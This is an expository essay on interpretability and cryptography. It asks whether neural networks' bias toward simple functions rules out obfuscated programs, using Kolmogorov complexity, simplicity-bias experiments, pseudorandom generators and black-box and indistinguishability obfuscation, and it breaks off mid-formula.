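# Short programs, cryptographic hardness and whether simplicity rules out obfuscation

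## The argument from simplicity and what description length means

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic units. A long list of numbers, called weights, determines what those units compute. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network makes few errors on a set of examples. Nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network follows, so interpretability researchers try to recover it from the weights. How much they can recover depends on the kind of program training produces. A program can be deliberately made hard to read with an obfuscator, which rewrites it to hide how it computes its function without changing the function itself. Cryptographers know how to construct very strong obfuscators, at least in theory. If trained networks were like obfuscated programs, recovering their procedures from the weights might be hopeless.

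One argument for optimism appeals to simplicity:

1. Training favours solutions of low complexity.
2. Obfuscated programs have high complexity.
3. So trained networks are not obfuscated.

This three-line version is a reconstruction, and nobody seems to have published it in exactly this form. The closest published argument is in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023), the transcript of a September 2023 debate between Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a critic of the field. Bushnaq starts from the fact that networks with more weights than training examples still do well on new data. Bushnaq argues that, by Bayesian learning theory, the function such a network learns must be simple, in the sense that it has a description shorter than the number of data points. The algorithm inside the network would then also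 have a description shorter than the list of weights, and the job of interpretability is to find it. Bushnaq contrasts this with a polynomial of degree 175 billion fitted to internet text, which would have about as many parameters as the language model GPT-3 but would amount to a lookup table and fail on the first new input.

Segerie objected that chess players memorise endgames, and that a network's heuristics might likewise be memorised and have no short description. Bushnaq granted that some parts of a network just store data, but thought one could set those aside, like the contents of a hard disk, and study the rest.

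Obfuscation does not come up in this exchange, but Bushnaq expects the shorter description to also be more structured and "a lot more amenable to reductionism". If the argument is right, learning theory implies that a short description exists, but concluding that it is also readable requires something like premise 2.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov complexity is the usual way to make "short description" exact. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine (a computer that can run any program) print $x$ and halt.

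A program that prints a million zeros needs a loop, a print instruction and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write. Doubling the number of zeros adds one bit. For a record of a million coin flips, almost certainly no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole record and prints it, so $K$ is about a million bits.

The "almost certainly" comes from counting. There are fewer than $2^{n-k}$ programs shorter than $n-k$ bits, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one in $2^k$ strings of length $n$ has a program more than $k$ bits shorter than itself. With $k = 20$, fewer than one coin-flip record in a million can be compressed by more than 20 bits. A University of Oxford commentary on neural-network research makes the same point by noting that the number of strings with complexity $K$ grows exponentially with $K$, so most strings have close to the maximum complexity.

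The definition mentions a particular machine, which looks arbitrary. Suppose Alice measures complexity on machine $U$ and Bob on machine $V$. Since $U$ is universal, somebody can write an interpreter for $V$ that runs on $U$. Let its length be $c$ bits. Alice can then take Bob's shortest program for $x$, put the interpreter in front of it, and run the result on her machine, so

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c.$$

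The same argument works in the other direction with another interpreter, so the two measures differ by at most a constant that depends on the machines and not on $x$. This is the invariance theorem. It makes the choice of machine nearly irrelevant for long strings. The choice can still matter for short strings, because the interpreter may be longer than the string, and for any given string one can design a machine on which it has a one-bit program.

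Another difficulty is that no algorithm computes $K$. If one did, a program could use it to go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. Suppose this program is 10,000 bits long, including the 20 bits for the number. (If it is longer, a bigger number works, and adds only a few bits.) It would then print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

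Compression still gives an upper bound on $K(x)$, because $K(x)$ is at most the length of any program that prints $x$, and a compressed file together with its decompressor is such a program. A compressor can therefore show that a string is simple but never that it is complex, since a shorter program may exist that nobody has found. This makes premise 2 harder to support, because it asserts high complexity.

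### The evidence that training favours simple functions

Experiments on premise 1 therefore use stand-ins for $K$. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so listing the outputs in a fixed order gives a 128-bit string for each function. There are $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions. The network learned 1,000 randomly chosen ones perfectly, so it can apparently represent nearly all of them.

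They then drew $10^8$ random settings of the weights, with no training at all, and counted how often each function came up. If all functions were equally likely, a sample of that size would almost certainly never contain the same function twice. In fact some came up again and again, and the frequent ones were simple. The measure here was Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a family of compression algorithms and roughly counts the new patterns one meets while reading a string from left to right. The probability of a function $f$ stayed under a ceiling of the form

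$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b},$$

where $\tilde{K}$ is the Lempel-Ziv score and the fitted constants were $a \approx 0.38$ and $b \approx 0$. An extra 100 units of complexity lowers that ceiling by a factor of about 270 billion. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest Boolean formula for the function, gave the same correlation.

Results for random weights may not hold for trained ones, so Valle Pérez and colleagues also trained the network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the other 64. They compared it with an unbiased learner that picks uniformly among all functions fitting the training half. When the target function was simple, the network found much simpler functions than the unbiased learner and made fewer errors. When the target was close to maximal complexity, the advantage disappeared.

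Some other property of networks might produce both the simplicity and the good performance. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested this by varying the strength of the bias towards simple functions. They used units with an S-shaped response (tanh), for which drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution weakens the bias. At the widest setting, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but these networks generalised much worse on simple targets than networks with the full bias.

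A factor of $10^{25}$ is too little because complex functions so greatly outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$. If each one has probability around $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity gets roughly the same total probability. If the probability falls off a little more slowly, the complex functions get most of the total. The journal version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (2025), describes the cancellation as exact.

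The cancellation matters for premise 1 because it makes a random network of this kind about as likely to land at a high level of complexity as at a low one. Each simple function is still far more probable than each complex one, and the training data then narrow down which functions are learned. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the probabilities from random sampling by how well functions at each complexity level fit the data. The result closely predicted the complexity of the functions that gradient descent, the standard training method, found over 1,000 random starts. As the training set grew, the learned functions concentrated around the complexity of the target. For the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), they instead used the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely a network's decision boundaries are packed. The pattern looked similar,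 although these systems were too big for the full calculation.

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) trace much of the bias towards simple functions to the architecture. They gave many kinds of network random weights, evaluated each on a grid of inputs, and measured the resulting function's complexity by the frequencies in its Fourier decomposition, the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and Lempel-Ziv compression. Networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, nearly always computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh or sine units, complexity rose steeply as either increased. Residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, reduced complexity, while multiplications between internal signals, as in the attention layers of language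 models, increased it. An untrained GPT-2 also produced fairly compressible text, on average over 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens.

So the bias comes from design choices, and other choices remove it. Teney and colleagues built one network with no preference among frequencies, but its random functions looked like white noise and it was useless in practice. They also found tasks on which the ordinary bias hurts performance. In one, a ReLU network trained to classify sums of integers by their remainder could fit the training data on harder versions of the task, but it generalised only on the version with the lowest frequency.

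In a follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues looked for such cases on more than 20 datasets. For each dataset, they learned a new response function for the network's units, tuned for performance on held-out data. On image classification, the learned functions were almost identical to ReLUs or their smooth relatives and improved performance very little. On 16 tabular datasets, they closed the gap between networks and decision trees, and on addition modulo 27 the network converged about ten times faster. The team measured complexity by total variation, which is how much the network's output moves up and down along a straight line between two training examples. Where performance improved, the networks also computed more complex functions. The team tracked complexity during training on one tabular dataset, and it rose steadily in every model.

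The experiments give decent support to a weaker form of Premise 1 than the slogan, namely that networks are biased towards functions that are compressible, smooth or low in frequency. Common architectures strongly favour simple functions before training, and gradient descent mostly preserves that bias. But a network trained on a complicated target learns a complicated function, and most of the careful measurements come from tiny networks. None of these studies measured Kolmogorov complexity. Doing so would hardly have helped for a 128-bit string, since the constant in the invariance theorem can easily exceed 128 bits.

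### Two things that can be complex

A gap that matters more for the argument is that all four studies scored functions, while obfuscation is a property of programs. The researchers fed inputs to a network, recorded the outputs and measured the complexity of the record. Two networks with entirely different weights and the same outputs would therefore get the same score, even though obfuscation concerns how a computation produces its outputs.

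A one-line program and a ten-thousand-line program full of pointless detours can both test whether a number is even. The complexity of the function is the length of the shortest program that computes it, so it is small and the same in both cases. The complexity of a program is the length of the shortest description of its text, and this may differ greatly between the two.

If premise 2 is about functions, it is false almost by definition. An obfuscator preserves the function a program computes, so if the original program was short, the obfuscated program also computes a simple function. Any score that depends only on inputs and outputs is the same for both programs, whether it uses $K$, Lempel-Ziv or Fourier frequencies.

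If premise 2 is about programs, it could at least be true, but premise 1 must then be about programs too, and the evidence for that is different and more limited. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) measures the complexity of the network itself by how far it can be compressed with some loss allowed. Grokking is the sudden switch from memorising to generalising that some networks make long after they fit their training data. With suitable regularisation (pressure during training against needlessly complex solutions), the network's complexity rose during memorisation and fell once the network generalised. Without regularisation, its complexity stayed high.

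*Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) considers looped networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, with weights of fixed precision. It proves that the smallest total weight size with which such a network can output a given string equals the string's Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, up to a logarithmic factor. Since $K$ is uncomputable, no training algorithm can find that minimum for every string, and the theorem does not show how close ordinary training gets.

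Even when both premises are about programs, premise 2 asserts different things under different measures. Under $K$, an obfuscated program must have no short description, not even one that would take centuries to unpack. Under a measure that also counts running time, a short description no longer makes a program simple if it is too slow to unpack. Under Lempel-Ziv, the program's text only needs to have few repeated patterns. Many things that nobody has obfuscated meet this much easier condition. For example, a standard compressor can't shorten the binary digits of pi, though a short program prints them.

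## Programs that are hard to read and functions that are hard to invert

Premise 2 also depends on what counts as obfuscated. How a program works can be hidden in its code, or the code can be clear while nobody can answer questions about what it does. The simplicity argument is about hidden workings, but an interpretability researcher could also get stuck on clear code.

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) reprints a good example of a program whose workings are hard to see, the 1998 winner of the International Obfuscated C Code Contest. The program is a small block of C that looks like random characters, but it only translates between text and Morse code. A competent programmer could write a clear version in an afternoon.

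*Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) gives an example of clear code, a Python program of about a dozen lines. The program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, checks whether each is the sum of two primes, and prints "Hello world!" if it finds one that is not. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow every line, but rereading the code doesn't help them tell whether it will ever print anything, because that depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742.

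Case and Ralston (2016), in *Non-Obfuscated Unprovable Programs & Many Resultant Subtleties*, prove that every program has a clear variant that computes the same function, although a given formal theory can't prove that it does. Let $T$ be a formal theory that covers arithmetic and proves nothing false, and let $p$ be a program that gives an output on infinitely many inputs. On input $x$, a new program $q$ spends a limited time (longer for larger $x$) looking for a proof in $T$ that $q$ and $p$ compute the same function. If it finds one, it outputs $p(x)+1$, and otherwise it outputs $p(x)$. If $T$ contained such a proof, $q$ would find it on all large inputs and differ from $p$ wherever $p$ gives an output, so $T$ would have proved something false. The search therefore always fails, and $q$ does exactly what $p$ does. A reader can see that the two programs agree even though $T$ can't prove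 it, and $q$ is longer and slower than $p$ by only small linear factors.

This difficulty is relative to $T$. A stronger theory that includes the assumption that $T$ proves nothing false can prove the conclusion by the argument above. Cryptographers need a more robust kind of difficulty, in which every efficient algorithm fails on nearly every instance.

### One-way functions and pseudorandomness

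An efficient algorithm here runs in time at most polynomial in the length of its input, and may use random bits. A probability is negligible, written $\mathrm{negl}(n)$, if it shrinks faster than one over every polynomial in $n$ as $n$ grows.

A function $f$ is one-way if an efficient algorithm computes it, but every efficient algorithm $A$ that tries to invert it almost always fails:

$$\Pr_{x}\big[f(A(f(x))) = f(x)\big] \le \mathrm{negl}(n),$$

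where $x$ is a random $n$-bit string. $A$ doesn't have to find the original $x$, since any input with the same output will do. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, because getting the primes back means factoring their product.

A pseudorandom generator (PRG) $G$ stretches a random $n$-bit seed $s$ into a longer string of $m$ bits. No efficient test $D$ can tell the result from a string $r$ of $m$ coin flips:

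$$\Big|\Pr_{s}[D(G(s))=1]-\Pr_{r}[D(r)=1]\Big| \le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

With unlimited time the test would be easy, since one could try every seed and see whether any of them produces the string.

A pseudorandom function (PRF) $F_k$ has a short secret key $k$. For a random $k$, an efficient algorithm can't tell $F_k$ from a function whose outputs are chosen independently and uniformly at random, even if it can query the function on inputs of its choice.

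If one-way functions, PRGs or PRFs exist, then all three do, because cryptographers know how to build each from any of the others. Nobody has proved that they exist. Bitansky, Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan (2016) point out in *Structure vs. Hardness through the Obfuscation Lens* that they can exist only if some problems whose solutions are easy to check have no efficient algorithm, and even that may not be enough. Everything below assumes that they exist.

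The code of a one-way function $f$ is public, and no rewriting of it would make inversion easy. If a clearer program for $f$ did, the inverting algorithm could include a copy of that program, and $f$ would not be one-way. The hardness can therefore be called inherent to the function. The Morse translator's obfuscation, by contrast, is gratuitous, because its function also has a short, readable program, and anyone who found that program could use it instead of the contest entry.

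A preference for simple programs might remove unnecessary obfuscation, but it can't remove inherent hardness, since even the simplest network that computes a one-way function is hard to invert.

A pseudorandom function (PRF) $F_k$ looks random to someone who sees only its inputs and outputs. But a program that computes $F_k$ normally contains the key $k$, and anyone who reads $k$ in the code can predict every output.

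### A readable program with a hidden input

Let $G$ be a pseudorandom generator that stretches 128 bits to 256. For any 256-bit string $y$, let $P_y$ be the program that takes a 128-bit input $x$ and outputs 1 if $G(x) = y$ and 0 otherwise. Its text consists of the code for $G$, a comparison, and $y$ written out as a constant.

Suppose Alice chooses $y$ by flipping 256 coins. She could get any of $2^{256}$ strings, and $G$ reaches at most $2^{128}$ of them. The chance that some input produces her $y$ is therefore at most $2^{-128}$, or about 3 in $10^{39}$, so her program almost surely outputs 0 on everything. Bob instead picks a random seed $s$ and sets $y = G(s)$, so his program outputs 1 on $s$.

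No efficient test can tell Alice's program from Bob's, even with the full text of both. Anyone with such a test could break $G$. Given a string $y$ that is either coin flips or an output of $G$, they could write down $P_y$ and run the test on it to learn where $y$ came from. No efficient test can do this if $G$ is a PRG.

(Strictly speaking, this is a statement about what happens as the seed gets longer. At 128 bits one could in principle try every seed, but a machine that checked $10^{18}$ of them per second would need about ten trillion years.)

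Running the program is no better than reading it. Barak and colleagues note that queries alone can't distinguish a circuit that accepts one random input from a circuit that accepts none, and the same is true of any program with a single hidden accepting input. With $P_y$, the source code doesn't help either. If the string came from someone else, even the person who writes $P_y$ may not know whether it accepts any input. *Witness Encryption and its Applications* (Garg, Gentry and colleagues, 2022) makes use of this kind of uncertainty. It describes encryption in which the solution to a puzzle serves as the key, and the sender can lock a message to a puzzle without knowing whether it has a solution.

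A solver's write-up, *jane street puzzle blog*, describes a neural network closely related to $P_y$. The network, made as a puzzle, computes MD5, a function that scrambles any input into 128 bits, and compares the result with a target stored in its biases (the constants that a layer adds to its sums). All the weights that the solver sampled were whole numbers, a sign that somebody had built the network by hand. Recognising MD5 explains every step of the computation, but it doesn't by itself give the input that the network accepts. That input turned out to be "bitter lesson", the title of a well-known essay on AI. Somebody who suspects that the input is an English phrase can try phrases, but this wouldn't work for a random 128-bit seed.

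By the counting argument for coin flips, Alice's $y$ almost certainly has no description much shorter than 256 bits, so describing the text of her program takes about 256 bits on top of the code for $G$ and the comparison. The text of Bob's program has a shorter description, which gives $s$ and computes the constant by running $G$ on it. Both descriptions need the code for $G$ anyway, so giving $s$ instead of $y$ saves about 128 bits. A learner that weights each program by $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of its text, would give Bob's program about $2^{128}$ times the weight of Alice's.

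This doesn't mean that such a learner would usually end up with a program like Bob's, because there are about $2^{128}$ times as many programs like Alice's, so the two groups get roughly equal total weight. Mingard and colleagues described the same cancellation for random networks. But the example still shows that a program that hides something need not be the more complex one.

The preference reverses if the learner favours simple functions instead of simple program texts. Alice's program computes the constant 0, which has one of the shortest possible programs. Bob's computes the function that is 1 only at $s$, and the plain program for it, "output 1 if $x$ equals $s$", needs 128 bits to store $s$. The learner would therefore favour Alice's function by about 128 bits.

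Both programs therefore have short, readable equivalents, so their obfuscation is gratuitous by the definition above, even though every line of $P_y$ is readable too. Even the best possible program for $G$ wouldn't let someone invert it. The best possible program for the function that $P_y$ computes would show the answer directly, but finding that program is as hard as breaking $G$. Computers check passwords in a similar way, by storing a scrambled version and comparing, so a thief who copies the file does not get the password.

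### Virtual black-box obfuscation

Bob knew $s$ and could design his program around it, but an obfuscator has to work on programs that other people wrote. In his survey, Barak uses a credit card number to explain what an obfuscator should hide. If a program prints the number when given the input 0, no obfuscator can keep it secret, because the rewritten program must print it as well. If the number only appears in a comment, the rewritten program should not reveal it. Ideally, someone who has the rewritten program's code could learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn by running the program.

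Barak and colleagues made this precise as virtual black-box obfuscation. They represent programs as circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed input length. The obfuscated circuit $O(C)$ must compute the same function as $C$ and be at most polynomially larger. In addition, for every efficient attacker $A$ there must be an efficient simulator $S$ such that, for every circuit $C$,

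$$\Big|\Pr[A(O(C))=1]-\Pr[S^{C}(1^{|C|})=1]\Big| \le \mathrm{negl}(|C|).$$

The attacker reads the obfuscated circuit. The simulator gets only the size of $C$ and query access to $C$, which the superscript denotes. So any yes-or-no fact that an attacker can extract from the code must also be available from queries. The definition limits the attacker to one bit of output because an attacker with longer outputs could print $O(C)$, and no simulator could match that for a function that is hard to reconstruct from queries.

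With an obfuscator like this, one could publish a program for $F_k$ without revealing $k$. One could also turn a secret-key cipher into public-key encryption by publishing its obfuscated encryption program. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had this idea when they proposed public-key cryptography in 1976.

But Barak and colleagues first showed in 2001 that no such obfuscator can exist for all programs. Their proof uses the fact that a program can take another program as input, but not a sealed box.

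Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be random $k$-bit strings. Let $C$ be the program that outputs $\beta$ on input $\alpha$ and zeros on every other input. Let $D$ be a program that takes another program as input, runs it on $\alpha$ for a limited time, and outputs 1 if the result is $\beta$ and 0 otherwise. An attacker who has obfuscated versions of both can run the obfuscated $D$ on the text of the obfuscated $C$. Since obfuscation preserves behaviour, the output is 1. With a program $Z$ that always outputs zeros in place of $C$, the same attack gives 0 (except in the unlikely case that $\beta$ is all zeros). So the attacker can tell $C$ from $Z$ almost perfectly.

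The simulator has no text of $C$ to give to $D$. It gets only zeros from $C$ unless it guesses $\alpha$, and it gets a 1 from $D$ only if it writes a program that happens to turn $\alpha$ into $\beta$. A polynomial number of guesses will almost surely all fail, so the simulator can't distinguish $C$ from $Z$, and the definition is not met.

This version needs two programs, $C$ and $D$, but they can be joined into a single program with an extra input bit that selects which one to run. The attacker then splits the obfuscated program into its two halves and feeds one to the other.

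For circuits, the obfuscated $C$ may be too long for $D$'s fixed-size input. Barak and colleagues solve this with encryption. Their modified $D$ outputs the bits of $\alpha$ in encrypted form, performs single gate operations on encrypted bits, and returns $\alpha$ when given an encryption of $\beta$. The attacker can then evaluate $C$ gate by gate on the encrypted $\alpha$, however long $C$ is. Someone with only query access to $C$ cannot do this because they can't see its gates.

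In *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020), the crucial difference is that the attacker holds a short representation of the circuit, while the simulator has only an interface to it. A short description is useful even when nobody can read it, because an attacker can still compute with it.

An efficient algorithm can recover the entire original source code from any program that computes one of these functions, however scrambled the program is. Obfuscation fails even if the obfuscator has unlimited time and only needs to hide a single bit. Under assumptions such as the hardness of factoring, the result holds even for constant-depth threshold circuits, whose units compare a sum of their inputs with a threshold, much like the units of a simple neural network.

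But this impossibility result offers little reassurance about interpretability. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and it resists obfuscation only because they designed it to. They left open whether useful classes of programs can be obfuscated, and they mention earlier constructions that achieve a form of obfuscation for functions that accept only one input, like Bob's.

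### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The same paper proposes a weaker goal that the proof doesn't rule out. Under indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), the black-box condition gives way to a comparison between programs. For every efficient $A$ and any two circuits $C_1$ and $C_2$ that have the same size $k$ and compute the same function,

$$\Big|\Pr[A(O(C_1))=1]-\Pr[A(O(C_2))=1]\Big| \le \mathrm{negl}(k).$$

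So the obfuscated program doesn't reveal which of the equivalent programs it came from. For example, if Goldbach's conjecture is true, a program that checks whether an even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes is equivalent to one that always answers "True". If the shorter program were padded to the length of the longer one, nobody could efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart.

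The definition of iO does not require the output to be hard to read. With unlimited time, an obfuscator can satisfy it by going through all circuits of the same size as $C$ in alphabetical order and outputting the first that computes the same function. Equivalent circuits of equal size then give identical results. If $C$ was a convoluted way of doing something simple, the result could even be clearer than the original.

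Efficient iO is a serious form of obfuscation because it hides at least as much as any other obfuscator could. Suppose another obfuscator $O'$ hides something about $C$. If we pad $C$ to the size of $O'(C)$, the two circuits have the same size and function, so $O$ applied to one looks the same as $O$ applied to the other. But anyone who has $O'(C)$ can apply $O$ to it, so neither result can reveal anything that $O'(C)$ hides. Cryptographers have since constructed efficient iO from well-studied assumptions, though the constructions are far from practical.

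The PRG alone leaves the comparison with $y$ visible in $P_y$, so a reader can suspect that some input might match. Obfuscating $P_y$ with iO hides that clue too. Alice's program almost surely computes the constant 0, so after obfuscation it looks the same to any efficient test as an obfuscated, padded program that just outputs 0. Bob's obfuscated program also looks the same as Alice's, since an efficient test that told them apart would break $G$. So nobody can efficiently tell Bob's obfuscated program from one that just outputs 0.

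### The trouble with a single program

All these definitions concern procedures that work on families of programs. An interpretability researcher usually has one network, and the formal notion is not meaningful for a single fixed program.

For any particular obfuscated program, there is a trivial, efficient algorithm that recovers the plain version. It ignores its input and prints the plain version, which is built into it. This algorithm exists even if nobody knows how to write it down.

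The black-box definition has the opposite problem, since it is too easy to satisfy when $C$ is the only program in the family. The simulator can have $C$ built in and can then do anything the attacker does, so even an "obfuscator" that returns its input unchanged would pass. Barak and colleagues remark that treating program sizes as constant would make obfuscation trivial. The definitions are not trivial in general because they require an algorithm, fixed in advance, to handle programs of every size, which is more than it could have built in.

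Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, works through the same problem for hash functions, which compress strings of any length to a fixed length. A good one should make it infeasible to find a collision, meaning two inputs with the same output. But there are more inputs than outputs, so collisions exist, and so does a short program that prints one. For a standard function like SHA-1, then, "collision-resistant" can only mean that no human being knows such a program. (Researchers published a collision for SHA-1 in 2017. The program that prints it had existed all along, in the mathematical sense.)

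The traditional remedy is to treat the function as a random member of a family. Rogaway finds this unnatural for SHA-1, since there is no sign that its designers drew it at random. It is more natural for a trained network, because training starts from random weights and usually shuffles the data, which makes it a randomised procedure that outputs programs. One could then call training obfuscating if, as the networks and their tasks grow, no efficient method recovers plain versions of more than a negligible share of the networks it produces. This would be a claim about training, and it would apply to any one network only as a typical draw. Unlike an obfuscator, which hides an existing program, training starts from data, so there may never have been a plain version to recover.

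Rogaway's remedy is to state results as explicit reductions that turn any known method of breaking a protocol into a way to find a collision. This works for a single object, such as a network that contains $P_y$ for some published $y$. Suppose someone gives a recipe for turning any adequate explanation of the network into a seed for $y$. Then anyone who can explain the network can also invert $G$ at $y$, so as long as nobody can invert $G$ at $y$, nobody can explain the network. This is probably the most that "obfuscated" can mean for one particular network. It is a claim about what people currently know how to do, so it could stop being true at any time.

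One could also penalize the interpreting algorithm for its own length, including any answer built into it. For Bob's program, however, building in the answer would add only about 128 bits, the length of $s$.

Algorithms with the answers built in are mostly not a problem for inherent hardness. A single network that computes $G$ can have up to $2^{128}$ different outputs to invert, and an algorithm of feasible size could contain the answers for at most a tiny fraction of them.

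## Why an obfuscated program can have a short description

Anyone who ran an obfuscator can describe the resulting program by recording what went into producing it, even though the program is huge, resembles random noise and hardly shrinks under an ordinary file compressor. Those features make premise 2 seem safe if it is about the text of programs, with $K$ as the measure, but they don't rule out this other description.

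An obfuscator $O$ takes a program $P$ and a string of random bits $r$, and outputs a new program $O(P;r)$. Once $r$ is fixed, running $O$ again on the same $P$ and $r$ gives the same text, bit for bit. A description of that text can therefore consist of the code of $O$, the shortest program that prints $P$, the string $r$ in full, and an instruction to run $O$ on $P$ and $r$:

$$K(O(P;r)) \le |O| + K(P) + |r| + \text{a logarithmic term}.$$

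The logarithmic term counts the bits needed to mark where one part stops and the next starts. For example, writing down the length of a string of $10^{11}$ bits takes 37 bits. The length of the obfuscated program doesn't appear on the right-hand side.

But $r$ can be very long. Obfuscators typically encrypt many small pieces of a program, each with fresh random bits, so $r$ may be about as long as the output. If different strings $r$ give different outputs, the bound can't be improved much, because there are $2^{|r|}$ outputs and, by the counting argument for coin flips, nearly all of them have complexity close to $|r|$ or higher. So premise 2 is true of a typical program from an obfuscator that uses truly random bits.

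### Replacing the coin flips with a seed

Now suppose that Alice doesn't flip coins. She picks a 128-bit seed $s$, stretches it with a pseudorandom generator $G$, and hands $G(s)$ to the obfuscator in place of $r$. The generator has to produce billions of bits, but that is easy. The standard cipher AES can do it by encrypting the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on with $s$ as the key. The description now only needs the seed and the code of $G$:

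$$K(O(P;G(s))) \le |O| + |G| + K(P) + 128 + \text{a logarithmic term}.$$

One might worry that an obfuscator with so little real randomness no longer hides anything. Take two programs $P_0$ and $P_1$ of the same size that compute the same function, and line up four versions:

$$O(P_0;G(s)), \quad O(P_0;r), \quad O(P_1;r), \quad O(P_1;G(s)).$$

No efficient algorithm can tell any of these from the next:

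1. Suppose an efficient algorithm $D$ could tell $O(P_0;G(s))$ from $O(P_0;r)$. Then one could test any string $z$ for randomness by computing $O(P_0;z)$ and running $D$ on the result. Since $O$ and $D$ are both efficient, so is this test, and it would break $G$.
2. $O(P_0;r)$ and $O(P_1;r)$ differ only in which program went in, and hiding that is exactly what an indistinguishability obfuscator does.
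3. $O(P_1;r)$ and $O(P_1;G(s))$ are covered by the first step, with $P_1$ in place of $P_0$.

If $G$ fools every efficient test up to an advantage of $\varepsilon_G$, and $O$ hides its input up to $\varepsilon_O$, an attacker's advantage in distinguishing the seeded obfuscations of the two programs is at most $2\varepsilon_G + \varepsilon_O$. Since $\varepsilon_G$ and $\varepsilon_O$ are negligible, this bound is too, so Alice's seeded obfuscator is still an indistinguishability obfuscator.

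The program obfuscated with $G(s)$ in place of $r$ also still computes the same function as the original. The definition in *Indistinguishability obfuscation* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2022) requires the obfuscated program to agree with the original on every input with probability 1, so it must do so for every choice of $r$, including $G(s)$.

Alice has to throw the seed away afterwards, or at least keep it secret. Anyone who gets her short description can read $P$ in it.

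### What the bound gives in numbers

A 2017 implementation reportedly turned the AND of 32 bits, a function that fits on one line of code, into a program of nearly 12 GB, or about $10^{11}$ bits. The exact size matters little here. Suppose the obfuscator's own code takes between $10^5$ and $10^6$ bits, which is 12 to 125 kilobytes of compressed source code. That is a guess, but a reasonable one for a research program. The description then looks like this:

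| Part | Bits |
|---|---|
| Code of the obfuscator | $10^5$ to $10^6$ |
| Code of the generator | about $10^4$ |
| The AND of 32 bits | a few hundred |
| Seed | 128 |
| Marks between the parts | under 100 |
| **The obfuscated program itself** | **about $10^{11}$** |

So the program has a description between about a hundred thousand and nearly a million times shorter than its text. Even if the obfuscator needed ten million bits of code, the description would still be close to ten thousand times shorter.

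Under $K$, premise 2 does not hold in general, because some obfuscated programs have very short descriptions. No efficient algorithm can distinguish these from obfuscated programs that lack them.

### The price of the obfuscator's code

However, a learner that prefers simple programs compares the simplicity of the programs that fit its data, rather than judging each one in absolute terms. The plain program $P$ is one of those programs.

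Suppose the learner starts by giving every program text $x$ the weight $2^{-K(x)}$. The plain program gets $2^{-K(P)}$. Each seeded obfuscated version gets about

$$2^{-(K(P) + |O| + |G| + 128)},$$

if the description above is close to the shortest. But there are $2^{128}$ seeds, and if they all give different programs, the weights add up to

$$2^{128} \cdot 2^{-(K(P)+|O|+|G|+128)} = 2^{-(K(P)+|O|+|G|)}.$$

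The length of the seed therefore cancels out of the combined weight of the obfuscated versions of $P$. The same happens with real coin flips, which also make the code of $G$ unnecessary. The $|r|$ random bits in each version's description reduce its weight by a factor of $2^{|r|}$, but there are $2^{|r|}$ versions. In both cases, only the length of the code reduces the combined weight.

That penalty is still very large. If the code takes $10^5$ bits, all the obfuscated versions together have $2^{-100{,}000}$ times the weight of the plain program, or about one part in $10^{30{,}103}$. More data can't change this ratio, because $P$ and its obfuscated versions give the same output on every input, so they fit any dataset equally well.

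The weak point in this calculation is the length of the code, since nobody knows how short an obfuscator can be. $K$ ignores running time, so the description could search for an obfuscator instead of containing one. It would contain a proof checker, the definition of iO and a list of cryptographic assumptions, and it would go through all possible proofs until it found one showing that some program is an indistinguishability obfuscator under those assumptions. This might shorten the code to some tens of thousands of bits, though the first obfuscator it found might be secure only at absurdly large sizes.

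Some obfuscation adds less to a program's description. Bob's program $P_y$ hides the one input it accepts, and the plain program for the same function is "output 1 if $x$ equals $s$". Both descriptions must specify $s$, so the hidden version's is longer by little more than the code of $G$. Even if a secure generator could be described in only 100 bits, the hidden version would have just $2^{-100}$ times the weight of the plain one, or about one part in $10^{30}$.

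The simplicity argument holds for an ideal learner, one that always picks the program with the lowest $K$. When a short, plain program does the job, this learner will not pick a version that also needs an obfuscator's code, because that code adds to the description length. The argument rules out only gratuitous obfuscation, not inherent hardness.

### Weaker preferences and ceilings

Real training doesn't minimise $K$, which is uncomputable anyway, so it matters how much of this survives when the preference for simplicity is weaker. Suppose the weights fall off as $2^{-aK}$ for some $a$ below 1. (One then has to cap the length of programs, since the weights would otherwise add up to infinity.) Each obfuscated version now loses only a factor of $2^{a|r|}$ for its random bits, but there are still $2^{|r|}$ versions. As a group they have about

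$$2^{(1-a)|r| - a|O|}$$

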